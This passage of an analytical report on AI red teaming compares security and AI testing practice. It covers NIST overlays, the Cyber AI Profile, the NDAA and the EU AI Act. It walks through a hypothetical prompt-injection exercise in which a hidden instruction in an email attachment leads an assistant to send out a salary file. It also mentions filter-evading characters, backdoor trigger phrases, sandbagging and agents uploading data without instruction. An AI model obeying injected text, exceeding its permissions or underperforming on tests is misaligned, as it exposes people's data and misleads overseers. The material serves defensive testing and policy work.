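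| Scanning | List the servers and databases that the chatbot connects to | None | Some |
| Vulnerability analysis | Decide which of their weaknesses are worth attacking | None | Some |
| Exploiting ordinary software | Reach the salary database through an unpatched server | None | Some |
| Exploiting the AI component | Talk the chatbot into revealing a salary | All | None |

Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security products, summarised the review in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025). According to this summary, 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with prompts typed directly into the model. About 5 per cent examined the databases from which some models retrieve information, 1 per cent examined training data, and none examined the infrastructure that runs the model. Only eight papers reported responsible disclosure of their findings. These figures are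 approximate at best, since the summary also puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85 per cent, while 93 out of 99 is 94 per cent.

A count of papers is weak evidence of what working teams do. Researchers publish what is new, so they have little reason to describe routine steps such as agreeing a scope with a client. Many academics attack a model on their own computers and have no client. Companies have good reason to keep their rules of engagement and unrepaired flaws secret. Even the "None" in the last row may reflect how papers are classified, because reviewers would probably label a paper about attacking a model as an AI paper, whoever wrote it.

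The count is better evidence of what a newcomer could learn by reading than of what AI red teams do. Someone setting up an AI red team in 2025 would have found dozens of papers on jailbreaks but, in this sample, none on how to plan an engagement.

### What working teams report

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature and examined cases from the AI industry. They found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what was tested, who did the testing, what resources they had, and what happened to the results. They accepted that companies might be doing good work in private, but argued that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every AI risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

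Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about the cases depend on what the companies chose to disclose. An exercise may have had a detailed threat model that never appeared in the public report. Their study also isn't independent of the later SEI work. Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari worked on this study, the SEI review and *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which partly explains why the three publications agree.

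Microsoft's account of testing more than 100 generative AI products suggests that at least one working team does more than the papers show. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe attacks under five headings: the system, the actor, the TTPs, the weakness and the impact. If the system is the payroll chatbot, the actor might be a thief, the technique a prompt injection, the weakness the chatbot's access to every salary, and the impact a leaked payslip. This is a threat model, but it has no separate heading for the attacker's time or prior knowledge, both of which the TLPT rules and the Common Criteria specify.

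The first of Microsoft's eight lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. The same model may summarise meeting notes in one product and change bank details in another, where a successful attack would do far more harm. Another lesson is that attackers don't need to "compute gradients", which means calculating which small changes to an input will most alter a model's output. Researchers often do this, but it usually requires access to the model's internals, and a plainly worded prompt may work just as well.

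One of Microsoft's cases did not depend on the model. The red team found that a video-processing AI app used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common free program for handling video (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That version had a flaw that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf and so reaches machines that outsiders can't contact directly. Testers who only typed prompts would have missed the flaw, but an ordinary vulnerability scan might well have caught it. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so outsiders can't tell how often its team finds such flaws.

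*Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with people who red-team generative AI in companies and universities. Those at firms hired to test other companies' systems described their work as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, which is close to the security meaning of red teaming. Industry teams more often focused on finding and reducing harms under tight constraints. Testing tended to come just before release, and users had little input.

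Late testing limits what anyone can do with the results. If testers discover on a Thursday that an agency's payroll chatbot can read every salary, and the launch is on Monday, the agency has time to add a filter but not to redesign the chatbot's access to the database.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The researchers chose interviews partly because they could rarely watch teams at work, since companies keep their exercises confidential and academics usually do the same until they publish. To discourage idealised memories, the interviewers asked about datasets and articles participants had already released. This probably made the answers more accurate, but it also tied the answers to published work, a limitation the SEI review shares.

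The most recent evidence on who does the testing comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which classifies earlier manual exercises. It lists 17 works in which people wrote prompts and four in which they evaluated results. It places nine works under subject experts, four under expert red teamers and two under crowdworkers. The TLPT rules instead count a tester's years of experience in attacking. A chemist may be the best judge of whether a model's answer would help a poisoner, but probably has no experience of breaking into servers.

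None of these studies counts the stages of real engagements. Based on the interviews and Microsoft's account, AI teams probably do more planning than the papers suggest, but this evidence doesn't show that planning is common.

### The case for a single practice

Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, mainly because attackers take the easiest path through a whole system, regardless of which parts are AI.

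Suppose the payroll agency's AI testers spend two weeks trying to make the chatbot reveal a salary and succeed once in 500 attempts. They accurately report that the chatbot is fairly secure. But a thief can still read any payslip on the first try by changing a number in the portal's web address, so the agency has learned almost nothing about whether salaries are safe.

Other faults arise only when the parts work together. For example, the portal might let the chatbot read every salary because the chatbot has to answer questions from every employee. The chatbot might pass on whatever staff number a user types because its developers assumed the portal would check permissions. Each part would work as designed, but anyone could get a colleague's salary by typing that colleague's staff number. An AI team that tested only the chatbot and a security team that tested only the portal could both miss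 this.

A secure system can also contain an insecure part. If the portal gives the chatbot only the logged-in employee's records, the chatbot can't reveal anyone else's salary, no matter how easily users can trick it.

Sinha and colleagues make proposals in three areas, beginning with threat models. They say AI teams should define an explicit threat model and keep to it. Teams should profile attackers using threat intelligence and data on how people use the system, and concentrate on harmful flaws that are likely to attract an attacker. This would change how researchers judge jailbreaks. A jailbreak that produces instructions anyone can find with a web search shows that the safeguard fails, but gives the attacker very little.

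This advice is hardest to follow for new systems. Banks can study years of thefts from other banks, while the payroll agency may be among the first to connect a chatbot to its salary database. Sinha and colleagues allow for speculative threat models, but a team testing a new kind of AI system might need far more of them than TIBER-EU's single scenario-X. It might have to base most of its plan on attacks that nobody has seen yet.

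Sinha and colleagues set out accountability duties for both sides. In the rules of engagement, the host organisation defines the scope, which attackers it is concerned about and what reports it expects. It also gives honest testers reasonable legal protection. The testers stay within those limits and report what they find. The two sides also agree who will warn other companies whose models have the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting a model's training data, which researchers reported to OpenAI. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Better coordination might have prevented this.

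The last proposals concern tools. Security testers can use Kali Linux, a free operating system with a large collection of testing programs, and Metasploit, a framework for running known exploits. In September 2025, by contrast, the open-source tools for AI red teaming were largely research code with few maintainers. They mainly tested the model and left out most of the software around it. Sinha and colleagues call on AI teams to share their tools, make them work with existing security tools, and build in logging and safety controls.

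Shared tools could also spread a narrow idea of the attacker. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* points out that the choice of tools makes some tests possible and rules out others. For example, a tool that sends a thousand hostile prompts to a chatbot is built on the assumption that attackers type prompts, and an agency that relies on it may never consider an attacker who edits a web address. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes many benchmarks built on the same assumption, although some newer ones simulate web browsing, office workflows and the use of other software.

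Security teams would also have to change how they test. One successful break-in is usually enough to prove that a server has a flaw, but a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend randomised tests, varied conditions and a deliberate search for rare failures. They expect security teams to manage the change because these teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

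### Three rival proposals

CISA's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) instead treats AI red teaming as one part of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which it considers part of ordinary software testing. It notes that software developers have used TEVV for more than four decades, and advises people who evaluate AI to build on that experience. CISA also defines AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party, which, taken literally, would exclude Microsoft's own team.

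A red team starts from an attacker's goals, whereas a software tester checks whether the system does what it is supposed to do. Software testing suits many AI failures. The agency could specify that the chatbot's answers must match its leave policy, then check its answers to thousands of ordinary questions. But a fixed set of tests doesn't adapt as an opponent does. If a filter blocks every question containing the word "salary", an attacker will ask about monthly pay instead.

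Majumdar and colleagues think both traditions are too narrow if they examine only the technology. They divide the work into "micro-level" red teaming of the model and "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system over its lifetime, and each level uses the other's findings. They recommend teams with several kinds of expertise that look for risks in how people and machines interact. At the payroll agency, such a team might notice that employees have stopped phoning the payroll office because the chatbot is quicker, so the clerks no longer hear about mistakes they used to catch.

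That finding is valuable, and a test of the model would never produce it. But it is hard to know when this kind of review is finished. A penetration test ends when the time runs out or the testers have covered the agreed targets, while "the interplay between technical and social factors" has no obvious boundary. An agency that buys such a review needs to say which decisions the review should inform, or it may get a long list of worries in no order of priority.

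One way to narrow the task is to start with the losses that matter most. The Software Engineering Institute's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI* (2026) combines war games with STPA-Sec, a method that starts from unacceptable losses and works back to how a whole system could cause them. For the agency, one such loss would be employees going unpaid on payday. The analysis would then cover the chatbot, the portal and the clerks only where they could cause that loss.

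Sinha and colleagues describe proposals to handle AI flaws separately from cybersecurity, with dedicated centres to coordinate disclosure and bug bounties with their own rules. Supporters argue that AI is different in kind from other software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming* (2025), a vendor-written article, distinguishes security red teams, which test networks, software and infrastructure, from AI red teams, which test a model's behaviour, decisions and outputs.

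Both sides have an institutional interest in the answer. A firm that sells AI testing benefits if customers see such testing as a separate discipline. The SEI runs one of the oldest centres for coordinating reports of software flaws, and its role would grow if AI flaws went through the same channels. FLARE-AI, a website for reporting AI flaws, already offers a compromise. It has its own form but can pass reports to the SEI's existing system, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (2026).

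### Flaws that nobody can patch

A programmer can fix the payslip flaw simply by adding a check that the user owns the payslip. When the testers try the attack again, it fails every time. But if prompt injection makthe chatbot obey an instruction hidden in an email, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the chatbot to ignore the wordings that testers found, but another wording may still work, and inspecting the numbers inside the model won't reliably show whether one exists.

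Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. One example is vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs (often images) altered so that a model produces the wrong output. Researchers had by then worked on them for more than a decade and had made little progress in preventing them.

This disrupts the last stage of a security exercise, when the flaws it found are repaired. PCI DSS requires businesses to correct exploitable vulnerabilities and test again, and a TLPT remediation plan includes an expected completion date for each repair. A developer can't honestly say when prompt injection will be fixed. People who believe that AI needs its own institutions could reasonably question the use of a find-and-fix process for flaws that nobody can fix.

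Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has unpatchable flaws too. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which routes internet traffic between networks, is insecure by design and too widely used to replace. In such cases the industry blocks known attacks where it can, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds other layers of defence.

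The comparison is fair, but it makes AI systems look easier to defend than they are. An attacker using Spectre generally has to run code on the victim's processor and needs considerable technical skill, whereas a prompt injection may need only a sentence in an email. It is therefore harder to protect a chatbot by making attacks difficult, especially since filters can fail badly. Srivastava and colleagues cite tests in which tricks such as invisible characters and look-alike letters got past widely used filters up to 100 per cent of the time.

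Limiting what a successful attack can achieve is more promising. Sinha and colleagues recommend designs that don't depend on a perfectly secure model. They also suggest recording AI flaws as security catalogues do, with one entry for a general type of weakness and separate entries for its occurrences in particular products. Prompt injection would stay open as a type, but the agency could close a particular case, such as the payroll chatbot forwarding payslips when instructed to by email, by removing the chatbot's ability to send email.

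This makes the timing of the test more important. The chatbot's permissions are easier to redesign while it is still a plan than in the week before launch, when many AI teams seem to do their testing. If anyone can download a model, its developer has to find problems before release, because it can't recall the copies afterward.

Unpatchable flaws are therefore a poor argument for separate institutions. But because of them, a test report has to cover more than whether a flaw was fixed. The agency also needs to know how much effort the attack takes, what the attacker gains, and which other safeguards the attacker would still face.

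### Failures that need no attacker

Sinha and colleagues call adversary emulation the defining feature of red teaming, so harms without an intruder are a bigger problem for them. They propose adding psychologists or sociologists to address harm to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists to address help with weapons. They also want to protect the testers, who may have to read disturbing material for days, much as content moderators do. Rules of engagement would then have to cover harm to the red team as well as to the host's systems, and the host might need to provide recovery services.

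Threat modelling works well for misuse. Someone who asks a model for help with a poison is an adversary, even though the victim is a third party and not the model's developer. A threat model can describe what that person wants, already knows and could find elsewhere. A chemist can then judge whether the model's answer would make a real difference.

It works less well when the chatbot invents a right to extra leave. Microsoft's five headings can cover this case, because its "actor" may be an ordinary user. But the user isn't trying to defeat anything, so there are no attacker resources to estimate and no TTPs beyond asking a question. The agency mostly needs to know how often the mistake happens, and attackers' methods are a bad way to find out.

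Suppose employees ask the chatbot 40,000 questions a year and it answers one in 200 incorrectly, for a total of 200 wrong answers. A tester who asked 50 typical questions would have about a 78 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. If the tester instead chose 50 questions that seemed likely to cause trouble, several mistakes might turn up, but counting them would reveal little about how often ordinary employees get wrong answers. To estimate that, the agency needs to test a large, representative sample of questions, which is closer to CISA's software testing than to a simulated attack.

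Unequal treatment raises the same issue. One unhelpful reply to an employee who writes imperfect English doesn't show discrimination, because the chatbot might have given everyone the same reply. To find out, the agency has to ask the same questions in different styles of English and compare the answers. A red team can suggest which differences to look for.

An AI agent might also be the adversary itself, using access that its developers gave it to pursue an aim they never intended. Sinha and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, which security teams already know how to test. Just as a bank may lend its TLPT testers a clerk's account, the payroll agency could give its testers the agent's account, with exactly the same permissions, and see how many salaries they could redirect before a person noticed.

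## Can the existing control be applied to an AI system?

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series of overlays, which would tell organisations which existing controls matter most for an AI system and how to apply them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that it chose this approach because many organisations already use the catalogue and know how to assess its controls, and because AI needs methods similar to those for any other software. But MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, quotes the concept paper as describing modern AI systems as "predominantly software" that brings different security challenges and risks.

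The paper proposed five use cases, which NIST later grouped into four volumes. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Planned volume | Use case | Example at the payroll agency |
|---|---|---|
| A | Predictive AI | A program that ranks job applicants |
| B | Generative AI | A chatbot that answers questions about leave |
| C | AI developers | The company that trained the chatbot's model |
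| D | Single agents and groups of agents | An assistant that reads and sends email |

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists an annotated outline of volume A but no public draft of any of the four volumes. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released the outline for a workshop and moved the target for the draft to the quarter ending in June. On 20 October it changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources, and the overlays will be voluntary. Agents come last in the planned order, although they are the systems that can do the most damage when an attack succeeds.

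### What the outline selects

Predictive AI estimates or classifies things from past data. The NIST (2026) outline uses two examples: a system that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applicants' résumés. It assumes the organisation rates the system as moderate-impact and has already implemented the moderate baseline. It then matches known attacks on AI to the controls that might stop them.

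NIST works out 11 controls in some detail and names another 48 as candidates, with no text beyond their titles. This is how the outline treats the controls that involve testing or looking for attackers:

| Control | Subject | Place in the outline | AI-specific text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-8 | Penetration testing | Candidate | None |
| CA-8(2) | Red team exercises | Absent | None |
| RA-5 | Vulnerability scanning | Worked out | When to scan and which AI components to include |
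| RA-10 | Threat hunting | Absent | None |
| SA-11(2) | Threat modelling by the developer | Worked out | Update the threats up to deployment; track weaknesses in models, data and tools |
| SA-11(5) | Penetration testing by the developer | Candidate | None |
| SA-11(9) | Interactive application security testing | Candidate | None |

The listing of CA-8 matters because the moderate baseline does not include it. If NIST keeps CA-8 in the final overlay, an agency that follows the overlay will have to run penetration tests on moderate-impact AI systems, but not on other moderate-impact systems. The absence of CA-8(2) is weaker evidence of what NIST intends, because NIST describes the list as incomplete and asked reviewers to point out gaps.

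NIST added discussion to all 11 controls but did not change their binding wording. It filled in a blank for only one, RA-5, under which organisations would scan when they deploy the system, after significant changes to the model or the pipeline that feeds it, and at intervals based on their own risk assessment. The same schedule would suit a red team exercise, because a result obtained before the supplier replaces the model is weak evidence about the new one.

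The RA-5 control also has limits when applied to an AI system. NIST links it to two kinds of poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or with the model itself. An ordinary scanner can find an outdated machine learning library that would let the attacker in, but it can't recognise a poisoned model, because the tampering changes some of the model's numbers and leaves no faulty version of a program to look up.

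The outline comes closest to describing an attack under SC-7(10), which concerns data theft. NIST suggests testing whether an attacker could plant data in a model and later use it to help extract other people's data. It adds that extraction works better the more the attacker already knows. A useful test would therefore have to state how much the testers knew at the start, but NIST doesn't specify how much that should be.

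### The list of attacks behind the overlays

The attacks come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy. It classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and gives each attack an identifier. In the outline, NIST prints these identifiers beside the relevant controls. For example, the identifiers for data poisoning and model poisoning appear beside AC-6, which limits people and programs to the access they need. This control can prevent an intruder from poisoning the training data by denying them write access to it.

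The identifiers in the outline don't include prompt injection, which makes sense for systems that take sensor readings or résumé data and not written instructions. An assistant that handles email needs at least three entries from the generative half of the taxonomy:

- Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), in which the attacker's instructions reach the model through something it reads, such as an email.
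- Prompt injection (NISTAML.018), which also covers a user who types the instructions directly.
- Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039), such as a mailbox or database that the model can open.

A red team could use these entries much as it uses ATT&CK, as a list of techniques to choose from. But the taxonomy's classification leaves out who the attacker is, how long the attack may take and whether anyone is defending the system. The team still needs threat intelligence to choose between the entries. The draft Cyber AI Profile, another NIST project, recommends AI research papers as a source, because new jailbreaks and prompt injections are more likely to appear there first than in the usual security bulletins.

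Some of the advice for predictive AI won't transfer to assistants. Under SI-3(8), NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, the way programs detect SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. SQL injection can be detected this way because database commands have a fixed grammar. An instruction hidden in an email is written in ordinary language, as are the legitimate requests around it, so a sentence like "Please send me the March file" could be either.

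On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, which focuses on agents and lists attacks on them in a separate index. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the identifiers that volume D will need are not final either.

### Adversarial testing in the Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. It proposes separate priorities for each outcome, from 1 (the most pressing) to 3, for securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

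Adversarial testing comes under two outcomes with very different priorities. Finding and recording vulnerabilities has priority 1 for securing AI systems because AI brings new kinds of vulnerability, and its entry refers to CA-8, RA-5 and SA-11(2). Learning from security tests and exercises has only priority 3, although its entry is the one that names "AI Red Teaming". That entry's specific advice for securing AI systems is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply."

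That advice is too brief to be very useful. The draft has no glossary yet, so a reader can take "AI Red Teaming" to mean anything from a covert attack on a live product to a few hours of typing rude prompts. Standard practice would also leave out several things that an exercise against an assistant needs. NIST may still change the entry. It closed the comment period in January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May, and its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

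### The defence act for fiscal 2026

Congress has gone further for the military, ordering AI security requirements in two sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA gives the Department of Defense 180 days to write a security policy for the AI it uses (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address data poisoning and jailbreaks, among other risks, and extend existing cybersecurity frameworks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

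Section 1513 concerns the AI that the department buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must develop a security framework for this AI, then add the framework to its procurement rules and to CMMC, the certification its contractors need.

CMMC, whose top level draws on SP 800-172, is the clearest link to NIST's standards. It no longer includes a red teaming practice, so extending it to cover AI will not bring back red team exercises unless the Defense Department writes them into the new framework.

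### A red team exercise for an email assistant

An organisation doesn't have to wait for volume D, because CA-8(2) already lets it define its own exercises. Suppose the payroll agency gives 20 clerks an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads each clerk's incoming email, searches old messages and attachments, and sends replies. It may answer anyone who has written to the clerk, but it needs the clerk's approval before it writes to a new address.

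The agency could fill the blank in CA-8(2) with the exercise below. The last column compares each row with an exercise against an ordinary network.

| Line | Exercise for the email assistant | Compared with a network exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A criminal gang abroad that sells bank details, has no access to the agency and has practised on a similar assistant | Unchanged |
| Goal | Obtain a file of invented salaries and account numbers that the control team has placed in one clerk's mailbox | Unchanged |
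| Time | Six weeks, unannounced, including weekends | Unchanged |
| Help | An ordinary employee's email account, after three weeks without success | Unchanged |
| Out of bounds | The model supplier's servers and employees' private accounts | Unchanged |
| Defences left on | Mail filters, the approval rule, the assistant's own safeguards, and security staff who don't know about the exercise | Unchanged, except for the assistant's safeguards |
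| Entry points | Any text the assistant reads: messages, attachments, calendar invitations, quoted replies | New wording |
| Systems in scope | The mail server, the 20 mailboxes and the assistant, with its model version, standing instructions and permissions | New wording |
| What counts as a compromise | The assistant sends any part of the file to the team's address, and no clerk asked it to | New wording |
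| Stop conditions | The assistant sends out a real person's data, or the team's text reaches a mailbox outside the 20 | New wording |
| Evidence | Every attempt, including failures, with what the assistant read, what it did and which model version was running | New wording |

The lines about the attacker are easy to reuse because the gang has the same goal and resources as before. Most of the lines that need new wording concern the assistant's tendency to act on what it reads.

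In a network exercise, a deceptive email works only if a person opens it and acts on it. An AI assistant reads every message, including those a clerk would have ignored, so the red team can attack at any hour. The hostile text might also arrive in a document that a trusted colleague forwarded in good faith. A list of network addresses and user accounts would not include these routes.

The definition of a compromise needs the most care. The team obtains the file without stealing a password or exploiting a programming error, and the assistant uses only permissions that the agency gave it. If the rules counted only unauthorised logins as compromises, the testers could take the file and the report would record no compromise. The exercise still fits the wording of CA-8(2), because an adversary has made one of the agency's systems disclose a confidential file.

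The scope has to include the model version because the supplier may change it during the exercise. Megas and colleagues warn that it can be impossible to predict the effects of a change to a model without making the change and testing the result. The agency can ask the supplier not to change the version for six weeks. If the supplier refuses, the report should give the version tested for each finding.

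The exercise is also harder to stop. Human testers stop when the control team tells them to, but their emails remain in 20 inboxes. An assistant might obey one of them the next day, or quote it in a reply to a colleague whose own assistant then reads it. The control team therefore needs a switch that cuts off the assistants' ability to send mail, and a list of every message to delete afterwards. It should also run the server behind the team's "outside" address, so that a real salary sent there by mistake stays under the agency's control.

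The evidence has to include failed attempts, because a model may ignore the instructions in an email nine times and follow them the tenth. It must also show who sent what. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to give AI systems their own traceable identities. Without one, the mail log would show only the clerk's name.

In one possible exercise, the team writes to a clerk as a new employee asking when payday is, and hides an instruction in the message. The assistant ignores this email and ten more like it. The twelfth has the instruction inside an attached form, and this time the assistant finds the salary file and attaches it to its reply. The approval rule doesn't apply, because the "new employee" has already written to the clerk.

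A filter on outgoing mail detects the account numbers and raises an alert. On Monday an analyst sees that a clerk has apparently sent a salary file to a stranger. When he calls her, she says she didn't send it, so he concludes that somebody has stolen her password, resets it and closes the case. But the attackers never had her password. The assistant still has access to her mailbox and keeps reading the team's emails.

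The agency learns that its approval rule has a gap and that its analysts have no procedure for responding when someone has manipulated the assistant. Megas and colleagues suggest that such a procedure could include reducing what the model can access, using logs to identify the problem, and restoring an earlier version of the model. A test of the model alone would have shown only that it sometimes follows hidden instructions, which the agency should have assumed anyway.

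As with any CA-8(2) exercise, the agency could choose something much weaker, such as sending 100 well-known prompt injections to a test copy of the assistant. If NIST includes CA-8(2) in volume D, it could prevent this by filling in the blank itself, which would help more than adding pages of discussion.

### What CA-8(2) cannot reach

CA-8(2) concerns adversaries who try to compromise an organisation's systems. It does not cover a clerk who asks an AI assistant for a scam email, or a user who asks for dangerous medical advice and willingly follows it, because neither compromises the organisation's systems.

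Jailbreaks are a borderline case. A clerk who tricks the assistant into writing the scam has defeated a safeguard that the agency relied on, so an assessor might accept an attempt to do this as part of a red team exercise. But Vassilev and colleagues list such misuse separately from violations of availability, integrity and privacy, which suggests that it fits the usual security categories poorly. Including jailbreaks because they defeat a safeguard would also have an odd result, since the exercise would cover an assistant that refuses until it is tricked but not one that writes scams for anybody who asks, which has no safeguard to defeat.

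Mistakes that no attacker causes are clearly outside the red team control. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy from their taxonomy unless an adversary causes it. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST deals with bias under CM-4, which requires organisations to analyse the impact of changes, and warns that a minor configuration change can introduce bias. An agency that screens résumés could compare the scores of different groups of applicants after every update, without imagining an adversary. This kind of work fits within SP 800-53 because NIST wrote the catalogue to protect against human errors and structural failures as well as hostile attacks.

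An agent can also cause a security breach by itself. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. For example, if a salary file is too large to email, the assistant might break the agency's rules by uploading it to a public website, which would expose the salaries as much as if the gang had taken them.

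Testers using the assistant's account can find out whether anyone would notice the upload, but not how likely the assistant is to attempt it. To estimate that likelihood, the agency has to observe the assistant on thousands of ordinary tasks, including some awkward enough that it might take a shortcut.

The agency's exercise also starts with the model as the supplier delivered it. If somebody poisoned the training data, the model may misbehave only when its input contains a phrase the attacker chose, and a team that doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it. SA-11(2) and SA-11(5) make the developer responsible for looking for such problems. In the outline, NIST assumes the developer's threat modelling is consistent whether the agency, a separate group or an outside vendor builds the system. An agency that rents a model may have no way to check this, so it has to write the testing it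 wants into the contract.

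## What adversarial testing do AI laws and standards require?

Since August 2025, the EU has legally required adversarial testing of the most capable AI models. The requirement is part of one sentence in the EU's AI Act, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Most other AI rules let the company running the test choose the attacker.

### Two articles of the AI Act

Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. A risk is systemic if it comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these companies must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, which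 includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks.

The article does not define adversarial testing, specify an attacker, set a minimum length or require outside testers. A recital mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A company could therefore have its own staff type hostile prompts and record the results. But the tools must reflect the state of the art, which gives a regulator grounds to reject a weak test. CA-8(2) contains no such wording for an assessor to rely on.

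Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to exploit their weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information.

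Article 15 requires the system to be built to be resilient, but it does not require anyone to attack the system to test its resilience. Article 9 does require high-risk systems to be tested before they go on sale, using metrics chosen in advance, but those tests need not be adversarial.

The article's reference to unauthorised third parties also leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in his CV telling the software to rank him first. He was allowed to send a CV but not to manipulate the ranking, so he probably counts as an unauthorised third party. A recruiter who uses her own login to push a friend up the list fits that description less well, although a security team would treat her as an ordinary insider threat.

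*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both articles. There is still time to fix those in Article 15, which now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

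### The Code of Practice on a model's behaviour

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can meet Article 55. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to keep their practice consistent.

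The Code uses "red-teaming" for two different activities. One examines what the model does, and the other examines whether somebody could steal it.

| | Red-teaming of the model | Red-teaming of the company |
|---|---|---|
| What it should find out | Whether the model could cause or help to cause large-scale harm | Whether an intruder could reach the model's files |
| Status | One example in a list of evaluation methods | "Frequent", as appropriate to the risk |
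| Adversary | People who might misuse the model, as described in the company's own scenarios | The attackers named in the company's Security Goal |
| Testers | Specialists, normally including outside evaluators | Not specified |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Not specified |
| Possible substitute | Another suitable evaluation method | Another measure that achieves the same objective |

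For the model's behaviour, signatories must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They write scenarios for each risk, which the Code calls "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The wider term suits scenarios in which the model causes harm without an attacker.

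In these evaluations, signatories must do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but they do not have to use red teaming. They must also check how well their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks or retraining that removes the model's refusals. A company would struggle to do that without what most people would call AI red teaming.

The Code is most specific about the attacker's means. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario. If a criminal gang could afford to retrain the model and connect it to hacking tools, for example, typing questions into the model is not an adequate test. Testers should also have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company then reports the risk both with its safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out, which resembles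 testing a cloud service with its firewall on and then off. Reporting both shows whether a low risk is due to the safeguards or to the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

Signatories must also show that their results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, which they can do by recording how the test environment differs from the real world. They must reduce the risk that a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly (sandbagging). These requirements don't involve defenders at work, so the evaluation does not show whether the company's staff would notice someone misusing the model.

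The Code's suggested qualifications for testers include a PhD or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, or three years of work in the field. Unlike the TLPT rules for banks, the list doesn't include experience in attacking, so a team of chemists could meet it without being good at jailbreaking models. The suggested 20 business days also have to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the evaluation, while a bank's testers get 12 weeks for the attack alone.

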